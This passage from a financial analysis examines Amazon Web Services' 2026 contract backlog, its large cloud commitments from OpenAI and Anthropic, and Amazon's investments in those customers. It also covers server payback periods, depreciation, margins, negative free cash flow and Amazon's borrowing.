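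| Anthropic | At least $110 billion | 10 years | Second quarter of 2026 |

The two OpenAI amounts add up to $138 billion, because Amazon describes the second as an expansion of the first "by $100.0 billion."

Anthropic announced in April that it would spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. The agreement covers Graviton chips and Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations of Trainium. Anthropic was already using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run its Claude models.

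Anthropic's obligations became clearer on November 2, when it filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic must spend at least $110.0 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036 and pay any shortfall. It can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach.

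These terms are much firmer than a reservation. Anthropic may still be able to delay its spending, depending on when it has to make up a shortfall. AWS can count on a fairly steady income if Anthropic has to do so every year, but if the shortfall is due only at the end of the agreement, Anthropic could spend little for several years without breaking its promise.

Amazon also makes commitments in its contracts with both companies about how well AWS's own chips perform. If a new generation of Trainium were slower than promised, a customer might have grounds to pay less or leave. The contracts therefore protect AWS better against weak demand than against its own engineering problems.

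Anthropic's minimum averages $11.0 billion a year, less than the $12.5 billion average for OpenAI's expansion. Yet Anthropic can use up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, while OpenAI has committed to using about 2, starting in 2027. Anthropic would probably have to pay far more than its minimum to use all 5 gigawatts. If so, AWS could earn more from Anthropic than the backlog shows, but it can't count on the extra revenue.

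### How much of the backlog comes from other customers

Amazon reports only a total for the backlog, so outsiders have to estimate each customer's share. OpenAI's $138 billion and the "more than $100 billion" that Anthropic announced add up to $238 billion, or 48 percent of the June backlog, if Anthropic is counted at $100 billion. Using Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion instead raises their combined share to 50 percent.

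| End of month, 2026 | Total | OpenAI | Anthropic | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 364 | 138 | Unknown | Up to 226 |
| June | 496 | 138 | 110 | 248 |
| September | 578 | 138 | 110 | 330 |

*Billions of dollars, assuming that the backlog includes the full value of each contract.*

By September, the two companies' share had fallen to about 43 percent. It may be somewhat lower, because the backlog no longer includes services AWS has already delivered to them.

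The backlog rose by $132 billion in the second quarter, and Anthropic's contract could account for as much as $110 billion of that. The amount may be smaller because the new agreement amended an existing one, and the March backlog may already have included some of Anthropic's earlier commitments.

The $82 billion increase in the third quarter is better evidence of broad demand. Anthropic's minimum was still $110 billion in November, so the growth must have come from other customers. It could include another large order from OpenAI. If it doesn't, AWS's remaining customers increased their commitments by about a third in three months.

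In April, Amazon named some of these customers when it listed new AWS agreements with U.S. Bank, Southwest Airlines, AT&T, Bloomberg and the U.S. Army, among others, but it gave no amounts. Meta's order for Graviton cores is probably one of the largest. The list also includes Nvidia, which sells AWS many of its chips, so Amazon is also both a customer and a supplier of Nvidia.

A backlog of $330 billion from other customers would be a strong foundation for a business with a run rate of $184 billion. It would be less secure if it came mostly from Meta and a few AI developers, whose orders could all weaken at the same time, than if it came from thousands of companies.

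### Amazon's investments in its customers

Critics call it circular financing when a company invests in its customers and they spend the money on its products. Like Nortel's loans to its customers during the fiber boom, this can make demand look stronger than it is.

Amazon announced its latest investment in Anthropic together with Anthropic's $100 billion commitment to AWS. The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* compares the deal to a "near-identical" $50 billion investment in OpenAI two months earlier.

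| | Invested by April 2026 | Further funding agreed | Total | Committed to AWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | Up to 20 | Up to 33 | 110 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 35 | 50 | 138 |
| Both | 28 | Up to 55 | Up to 83 | 248 |

*Billions of dollars.*

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and another $5 billion in April. The total has since reached about $18 billion, so Amazon has presumably provided some of the remaining $20 billion already.

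Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent all of Amazon's money on AWS, it would cover only a third of what they have promised to spend there. The rest has to come from their customers, other investors or lenders. But Amazon's money could cover a much larger share of the early payments. The $50 billion for OpenAI equals four years of its new commitment, and the $20 billion for Anthropic equals almost two years of its minimum.

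Anthropic's $20 billion is particularly close to what the critics describe. Anthropic can draw on the money only as AWS delivers computing capacity, so Amazon provides the funds at about the time it starts billing Anthropic. In return, Amazon gets notes that convert into Anthropic shares, or the shares themselves once Anthropic is publicly traded.

Amazon has to invest the remaining $35 billion in OpenAI when OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares in the United States, subject to some conditions. The obligation ends if neither has happened by the end of 2028. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that OpenAI's listing is now expected in 2027, so Amazon may have to invest the money in the same year it increases its capital spending.

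These deals also affect free cash flow. Suppose Amazon buys $10 billion of a customer's shares and the customer spends the money on AWS. Amazon has the same amount of cash as before, apart from the cost of providing the service. But free cash flow counts the $10 billion from the customer and leaves out the $10 billion Amazon paid for the shares. AWS's sales also rise by $10 billion.

In effect, Amazon has exchanged computing for shares. That may be a good trade if the shares hold their value, but if they become worthless, Amazon will have provided the computing for nothing.

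By the end of March, Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at $74.2 billion, after investing $8 billion. That figure was based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic, which had risen to $965 billion by June, according to Fortune (2026).

The gains have made Amazon's profits hard to interpret. It recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. In the second, its non-operating income, mostly from Anthropic, was $53.4 billion, about two-thirds of its profit before tax. Net income fell from $62.6 billion that quarter to $20.7 billion in the third. That was slightly lower than a year earlier, mainly because the 2025 figure included a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

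These gains don't count toward AWS's sales or operating income, so they don't exaggerate demand for its services. But they leave Amazon more exposed to Anthropic. If Anthropic got into trouble, Amazon could lose a large customer and also have to write down its investment.

The price Amazon paid for its April stake in Anthropic weakens the comparison with Nortel. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon invested at a $350 billion valuation, when other investors were offering more than $800 billion. At their valuation, Amazon's $5 billion stake would have been worth more than $11 billion. If Amazon had been desperate for sales, it would have had to offer Anthropic easy terms, but Anthropic, the customer, gave Amazon a bargain. Anthropic may have accepted the low price partly to secure scarce chips.

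Other suppliers are also funding Anthropic. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the filing's exhibits describe $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's rent for chips, and $30 billion of funding that Google can tie to revenue targets. Interest on the Broadcom notes compounds instead of being due in cash, so Anthropic pays less now but owes more later. Amazon has agreed to limit its stake in Anthropic to 12 percent.

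### Whether Anthropic and OpenAI can pay

The best reply to the charge of circular financing is that both companies also earn money from customers unconnected to Amazon. Anthropic's sales are growing very quickly, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

| Anthropic | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.4 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
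| Operating profit or loss | | 1.0 | −0.6 |

*Billions of dollars.*

Anthropic's revenue rose more than twelvefold in a year. Over the previous 12 months, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000, and about 250 of them each brought in more than $10 million. Amazon's investments can't explain sales on this scale, but some of the sales do come through Amazon, because more than 100,000 customers use Claude through its Bedrock service.

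Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program and $5.0 billion of computing capacity rented at short notice. It says this capacity costs much more than what it gets under multi-year contracts. That suggests Anthropic was short of computing capacity in the summer and would probably give up its short-term rentals first if it had to cut spending.

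Anthropic's net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is much less alarming than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that it came from revaluing convertible notes as the company's shares became more valuable. Amazon holds notes of this kind, so the same rise in share value produced large gains in Amazon's accounts and contributed to Anthropic's loss. Anthropic's operating loss for the six months was $693 million, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow at positive $3.9 billion.

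Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Its minimum commitment to Amazon is only 12 percent of that total. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A year of sales at that rate wouldn't cover those payments, let alone salaries and other costs.

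For now, Anthropic has plenty of money to make up the difference. It held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay almost two years' commitments at that rate with no revenue. Most of this came from investors, from whom Anthropic has raised $141 billion, according to Mowshowitz.

If Anthropic paid the remaining $826 billion or so evenly over two decades, it would pay a little over $40 billion a year. Its revenue is already running at $68 billion a year. But many of the payments are due sooner than an even schedule would require, and Anthropic has other costs to pay. It probably doesn't need to keep growing at its recent pace to honor the contracts, but it couldn't honor them if sales fell for a long time.

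The greatest risk is that Anthropic's customers have promised much less than Anthropic has. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, while Anthropic is bound to its suppliers for years. A company that switches to a cheaper model can stop paying Anthropic within weeks. AWS's "line of sight" therefore covers what Anthropic has agreed to buy, but demand in 2030 depends on customers who haven't committed to buying anything then.

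Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September as a year earlier, which is encouraging. But few have been large customers for long, so there is little evidence of what they would do in a recession. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, even though its revenue grew 47 percent from the previous quarter. If customers are moving between Anthropic and OpenAI, AWS is somewhat protected because both companies are its customers. A fall in overall AI spending would be more dangerous for AWS.

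OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge than Anthropic's because it has not published accounts as detailed. Such accounts would help investors compare its revenue with everything it owes, but OpenAI is not expected to list its shares until 2027. Its commitment to AWS is the largest known, followed by Anthropic's, and much of its use of Trainium is still to come.

### If a large customer pays late or renegotiates

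Suppose a customer has promised AWS $110 billion over ten years, or $11 billion a year, and AWS has installed all the capacity the contract requires. At AWS's average operating margin of 38.7 percent, the contract would bring in about $4.3 billion of operating income a year, after $6.7 billion of costs.

If the customer stops using and paying for the capacity for a year, AWS saves some electricity, but its buildings and servers keep losing value. If AWS can avoid a quarter of the costs, it saves $1.7 billion, but its operating income still falls by $9.3 billion, more than twice the profit it had expected from the customer.

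| What happens | Lost sales per year | Lost operating income per year | Share of AWS's current operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capacity stands idle | 11.0 | 9.3 | 13% |
| AWS rents it to others for 30 percent less | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5% |
| The customer takes 15 years to spend the money, and a third of the capacity stands idle | 3.7 | 3.1 | 4% |
| AWS gives the customer a 20 percent discount | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3% |

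*Billions of dollars, compared with AWS's third-quarter operating income multiplied by four.*

A slower schedule would do real damage to AWS even if the total the customer had promised stayed the same. A 20 percent discount would cut AWS's profit on the contract roughly in half, because providing the service would cost as much as before.

During a shortage, AWS could probably find another customer for the capacity quickly and might even charge more, so the timing of the trouble matters as much as its size. If one AI developer loses customers to another, the developer that gains them will want the capacity. But if demand for AI falls everywhere, the other developers will have idle machines too, and AWS may have to accept a much lower price.

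Anthropic's minimum and OpenAI's expansion together average $23.5 billion a year. If both companies stopped paying and all that capacity stood idle, AWS's operating income would fall by about $20 billion, or 28 percent of its current level, under the same assumptions. AWS would still be very profitable. The loss would be smaller if they stopped paying before AWS had ordered the servers, although Amazon would already have paid for many of the buildings.

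A contract would entitle AWS to payment, but a customer that had run out of cash couldn't pay. AWS might then do better to accept a lower price or a slower schedule than to force the customer into bankruptcy. As a shareholder in the customer, Amazon would have another reason to be lenient, since a concession that cost AWS money could protect the value of Amazon's stake.

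## Whether the spending can earn its cost back

Jassy's case for the spending depends on how soon servers earn back their cost and how long they keep earning. On the July call, he said servers and networking equipment earn back their cost in a little less than three years on average, according to StatementDog's transcript. That is well short of their useful life of five or six years and of the five-year contracts that most AI customers now sign. All these figures come from Amazon.

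### What a server earns

Suppose a server costs $100 and brings in $33.30 a year after electricity and other running costs. It pays for itself in about three years, and everything it earns after that is profit.

| Years in use | Total cash returned | Profit | Yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $100 | None | 0% |
| 4 | $133 | $33 | 13% |
| 5 | $167 | $67 | 20% |
| 6 | $200 | $100 | 24% |

The yearly return works like the interest rate on a savings account. Someone who put $100 in an account paying 20 percent a year could take out about $33 a year for five years before the money ran out.

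The fourth and fifth years of use turn a server that earns nothing into an excellent investment, while a sixth year adds only 4 points. Whether AI servers last three years or five therefore matters much more than whether they last five or six.

Actual returns would be lower. Amazon buys servers a few months before it starts using them, and a six-month wait would cut the five-year return from 20 percent to about 16 percent. Falling prices could reduce it more. The five-year return would be about 12 percent if the server's earnings fell by 10 percent a year, and about 5 percent if they fell by 20 percent a year.

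A five-year contract at a fixed price would protect Amazon from falling prices for most or all of the server's life, as long as the customer paid. But some customers may have promised to spend a certain amount rather than to rent particular machines. They could move to newer chips after two or three years, and AWS would have to find someone else to rent the old ones. Anthropic's agreement, for example, covers several generations of Trainium chips.

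### Adding the cost of the building

Jassy's three-year figure covers only servers and networking equipment. To include the building, suppose Amazon spends another $50 on it for every $100 of servers, and pays for it two years before it opens. The $50 is invented because Amazon doesn't publish the split. The example also assumes that Amazon replaces the servers every five years, and that each new set costs and earns the same as the first.

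| Sets of servers | Years after opening | Yearly return on building and servers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3% |
| 2 | 10 | 8% |
| 6 | 30 | 10% |

The first set of servers earns back the cost of the building but little more. Most of the improvement comes from the second set, so Amazon needs demand to last well into the 2030s, though not for 30 years. A typical five-year contract covers only the first set, while Anthropic's ten-year minimum would cover about two.

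Jassy expects later generations of servers to have better economics because Amazon won't have to pay for the building again. The table already includes that advantage, but it leaves out the cost of refitting old buildings. AI servers need more and more power and cooling in the same space, so a data center designed for 2026 servers may need expensive changes before it can hold 2036 servers.

Amazon also makes longer commitments to its electricity suppliers than most AI customers make to AWS. Some of its energy contracts run for 20 years, according to its first-quarter filing, and those it must revalue every quarter had about 15 years left on average. Amazon can generally end these contracts early by paying a fixed penalty.

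### How long AI chips stay useful

Amazon raised its estimate of its servers' useful life from three years to four in 2020, to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. In 2025 it went back to five years for some servers and networking equipment, because AI technology was developing faster. It also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024. The 2025 reduction makes the current estimate more believable, because a shorter useful life lowers Amazon's reported profit.

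Some critics think five or six years is still too long. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were overstating how long AI equipment lasts to make their profits look better. He pointed out that new chips replace old ones every two or three years. He estimated that the companies would understate their depreciation (the share of an asset's cost counted as an expense each year) by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

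Burry's complaint is about reported profit. Changing a server's useful life in the accounts doesn't change how much cash it brings in, but it could have a large effect on AWS's reported profit. Suppose $8 billion of AWS's third-quarter costs were depreciation on servers with five-year lives. Four-year lives would add $2 billion to that cost and cut AWS's operating margin from 38.7 percent to about 34 percent. With three-year lives, the margin would be about 27 percent. AWS would still look very profitable, even though a server that lasted only three years would barely have earned back its price.

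The investment is better judged by how long customers will pay to use an old chip. Developers want the newest chips to train their largest models, but an older one can still handle simple requests, and it makes money as long as customers pay more than it costs to run.

So far the evidence mostly supports Amazon. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in late 2025 that customers had booked all its A100s, an Nvidia chip introduced in 2020. AWS had largely sold out of Trainium2 by April 2026, when Trainium3 was already shipping. Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for computing rented at short notice also suggests that spare chips, probably including older ones, could be rented out at a good price that summer.

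But all these examples come from a shortage, when customers accept whatever chips are available. CoreWeave and Amazon also have an interest in persuading investors that chips last. Trainium2 was less than two years old in April, so its popularity then is a poor guide to what it will earn in its fifth year.

A shortage of electricity could even lead AWS to replace chips that still work and make money. For example, an old server might earn $20 a year, while a new one costing $100 would earn $60 a year using the same power. AWS could run both if it had power to spare. Otherwise, replacing the old server would raise earnings by $40 a year, enough to pay for the new one in two and a half years.

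### Whether AWS can keep its profit margins

According to *Amazon postQ* (Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla, 2026), AWS's operating income in the second quarter was $16.6 billion, 21.5 percent more than analysts had expected. Its margin was more than 5.5 percentage points above their forecast. A JPMorgan analyst noted on the July call that many people had assumed AI would be less profitable than ordinary cloud services, at least at first.

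An accounting gain on energy contracts raised the second quarter's margin from about 38.1 percent to 39.4 percent, so the third quarter's 38.7 percent may have been a slight improvement rather than a decline.

These margins don't yet reflect most of the cost of the new data centers, because companies don't start depreciating an asset until they use it. In the 12 months to March 2026, Amazon spent $151.0 billion on property and equipment and recorded $70.4 billion in depreciation and similar costs, including some for leases and video content. In the first quarter, those charges rose 33 percent from a year earlier, while purchases rose 77 percent.

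If AWS spends $100 billion in 2026 on servers that last five years and $60 billion on buildings that last 30, that year's spending alone will eventually add $22 billion a year in depreciation to its costs. AWS's operating income is running at about $71 billion a year, so it will need a lot of new sales just to keep its profit from falling.

In October, Jassy said that AI margins were "rapidly improving" and well ahead of core services' margins at a similar stage, Millward reports. That is encouraging, but AI could be more profitable than the young AWS was and still less profitable than core services are now. For example, if AI made up 15 percent of AWS's sales and had a margin of 20 percent, core services would need a margin of about 43 percent to produce AWS's second-quarter average. If AI then grew to half of sales and neither margin changed, AWS's overall margin would fall to about 31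 percent.

Amazon's own chips could prevent some of that decline. Jassy expects AWS's operating margin to be several percentage points higher with Trainium than if it relied on other companies' chips for inference.

### What the growth forecast requires

AWS sold $125.8 billion of services in the first nine months of 2026. If it sells about another $50 billion in the fourth quarter, its 2026 sales will total about $176 billion. Growth of 40 percent a year would raise that to $246 billion in 2027 and $345 billion in 2028. AWS would have to add about $70 billion of sales in 2027 and $99 billion in 2028, compared with about $47 billion in 2026.

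AWS is already growing fast enough to increase its sales by 40 percent a year, which takes growth of about 8.8 percent a quarter. Its sales rose by 8.9 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026. But it would have to keep up that pace for nine more quarters. By the end of 2028, it would be adding nearly $8 billion of sales a quarter, about twice what it added in the third quarter of 2026.

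The new sales can be compared roughly with what AWS is spending to get them. Its share of the 2026 plan may be about $160 billion. If "meaningfully more" in 2027 means 25 percent more, AWS will spend $200 billion that year, for a total of $360 billion. In return, its annual sales would be $169 billion higher in 2028 than in 2026. (The match isn't exact, because some of the money will pay for later growth or replace old machines, while earlier and later spending will also contribute.)

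To earn 10 percent a year before tax on $360 billion, AWS would need $36 billion of additional operating income, or 21 percent of the additional sales. At its current margin of 38.7 percent, it would earn about $65 billion on those sales, a return of 18 percent. So if sales grow as Jassy predicts, AWS could make a decent return even if its new business were only slightly more than half as profitable as its existing business.

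Slower growth would be more dangerous than a somewhat lower margin. In every case in the following table, AWS spends $360 billion but avoids a quarter of the running costs and depreciation on capacity it can't sell.

| Growth in 2027 and 2028 | Sales in 2028 | Increase since 2026 | Additional operating income | Yearly return before tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 345 | 169 | 65 | 18% |
| 35% | 321 | 145 | 45 | 12% |
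| 30% | 297 | 121 | 25 | 7% |
| 25% | 275 | 99 | 6 | 2% |

*Billions of dollars.*

If AWS's sales grew by 30 percent a year, which would be remarkable for a company of its size, the return would still fall by more than half. Growth near that rate is realistic, because sales would grow by about 28 percent a year if they had the same relationship to power capacity as they did from 2022 to 2025.

The table probably overstates the damage from weak demand, because AWS could order fewer servers. However, it would already have paid for many of the buildings.

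The investor Tunguz argues that Jassy's trillion-dollar forecast depends mainly on how quickly companies add AI to the applications they already run. Jassy told analysts he didn't know whether demand from these companies would grow as steeply as demand from the AI labs has.

### Why free cash flow is negative

Amazon's operating cash flow has kept growing, but its spending has grown much faster.

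| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Net spending on property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | −7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

*Billions of dollars.*

In the year to September 2026, operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, or 29 percent, while net spending rose by $94.8 billion. As recently as 2024, Amazon had free cash flow of $38.2 billion.

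A company can run short of cash even if every investment it makes is good. In this example, the same $100 server brings in $33.30 a year, starting the year after Amazon buys it, and Amazon spends $100 on servers in the first year, $150 in the second and $225 in every year after that.

| Year | Spending on servers | Free cash flow if servers last five years | Free cash flow if they last three |
|---|---|---|---|
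| 1 | 100 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 150 | −117 | −117 |
| 3 | 225 | −142 | −142 |
| 4 | 225 | −67 | −67 |
| 5 | 225 | 8 | −25 |
| 6 | 225 | 83 | 0 |
| 7 | 225 | 125 | 0 |

In this example, the servers last five years and earn 20 percent a year, but free cash flow gets worse until spending stops growing. If spending kept rising by 50 percent a year, free cash flow would never turn positive. Under steady growth, it can be positive only if spending grows by less than 20 percent a year. Amazon plans to spend 71 percent more in 2026 than it did in 2025, so its free cash flow would probably be negative even if the investments are excellent.

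Amazon's negative free cash flow is also what one would expect if the investments are terrible. For the first four years, servers that last three years and earn nothing produce exactly the same free cash flow as servers that last five. It is therefore a mistake to treat negative free cash flow as proof of waste or as a sign of healthy growth. The difference appears only when the first large batches of servers reach their fourth and fifth years, which will be between about 2028 and 2030 for the AI chips Amazon installed in 2024 and 2025.

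Jassy writes in his shareholder letter that AWS went through the same cycle during its first period of rapid growth and "liked the results." He expects free cash flow to recover once sales grow faster than capital spending. On the July call, he said this would happen "at some point." But AWS built its earlier business more gradually, so Amazon had less money at stake before it could see how long its servers would keep earning money.

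The shortfall could last for several years. Suppose Amazon's operating cash flow is about $175 billion in 2026 and keeps growing by 29 percent a year. If capital spending rises by 25 percent in both 2027 and 2028, free cash flow will be between about −$45 billion and −$53 billion in each year from 2026 to 2028, or nearly −$150 billion in total. If capital spending stays at its 2027 level in 2028, free cash flow will be positive that year.

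Amazon will also need cash for its investments in AI companies, which free cash flow doesn't include. It has agreed to invest up to $15 billion more in Anthropic, according to Herrera, and may have to pay the remaining $35 billion it promised OpenAI.

### Borrowing, leases and credit ratings

Amazon has been borrowing heavily. Its long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $119.1 billion in March 2026, partly because it sold €14.5 billion of bonds. In July it set out to raise at least $25 billion more, according to *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). In September it sold bonds in British pounds for the first time. It sold more than it had planned, but demand was weaker than for a similar sale by Alphabet, according to *Amazon (AMZN)’s Debut Sterling Bond Sale Prices Bigger* (Insider Monkey, 2026).

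On December 1, Amazon priced a $13 billion sale of convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares. The bonds pay 0.75 percent a year and come due in January 2030, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Amazon prices $13 billion convertible bond sale*. Investors accept the low rate because they will profit if Amazon's shares rise above about $341, 30 percent above that day's price.

The bonds cost Amazon more than the interest on them. Amazon is spending about $1.39 billion of the proceeds on contracts that limit how much the new shares would dilute existing shareholders' stakes. Including that expense, the bonds cost about 4.5 percent a year. Amazon may use the rest for capital spending, acquisitions or repaying other debt, according to Morningstar's *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering* (2026).

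If Amazon has repaid none of this debt, it owes at least $157 billion, which is less than its operating cash flow for the past 12 months. In March it also held $143.1 billion of cash and easily sold securities, and in the first quarter it earned more interest ($1.1 billion) than it was charged ($0.8 billion). Amazon is unlikely to run out of money soon, but several more years of heavy borrowing would leave it less room for mistakes.

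At the end of 2025, Amazon had committed to about $218 billion in future lease payments, including $96 billion on leases that hadn't started. Some of these leases are for warehouses, offices and stores. Payments on operating leases rose from $10.5 billion in 2023 to $15.0 billion in 2025, according to the *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*. These payments reduce free cash flow when Amazon makes them, so the figure doesn't include payments still to come.

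Microsoft has been more cautious. According to Tunguz, it spent $35.8 billion on capital projects in the second quarter of 2026, compared with Amazon's $53.1 billion, and had free cash flow of $19.6 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

Credit ratings are a useful guide to whether these companies can repay their debts, but a much weaker guide to whether their data centers will pay off. S&P Global Ratings expects the six biggest American hyperscalers to spend more than $7 trillion in the five years through 2030, according to *Are credit rating agencies getting fed up with hyperscalers?* (Nangle, 2026). S&P considers the return on AI investment critical to its ratings, but the companies don't give the agency a figure for it, so the agency assumes that the investments will pay off.
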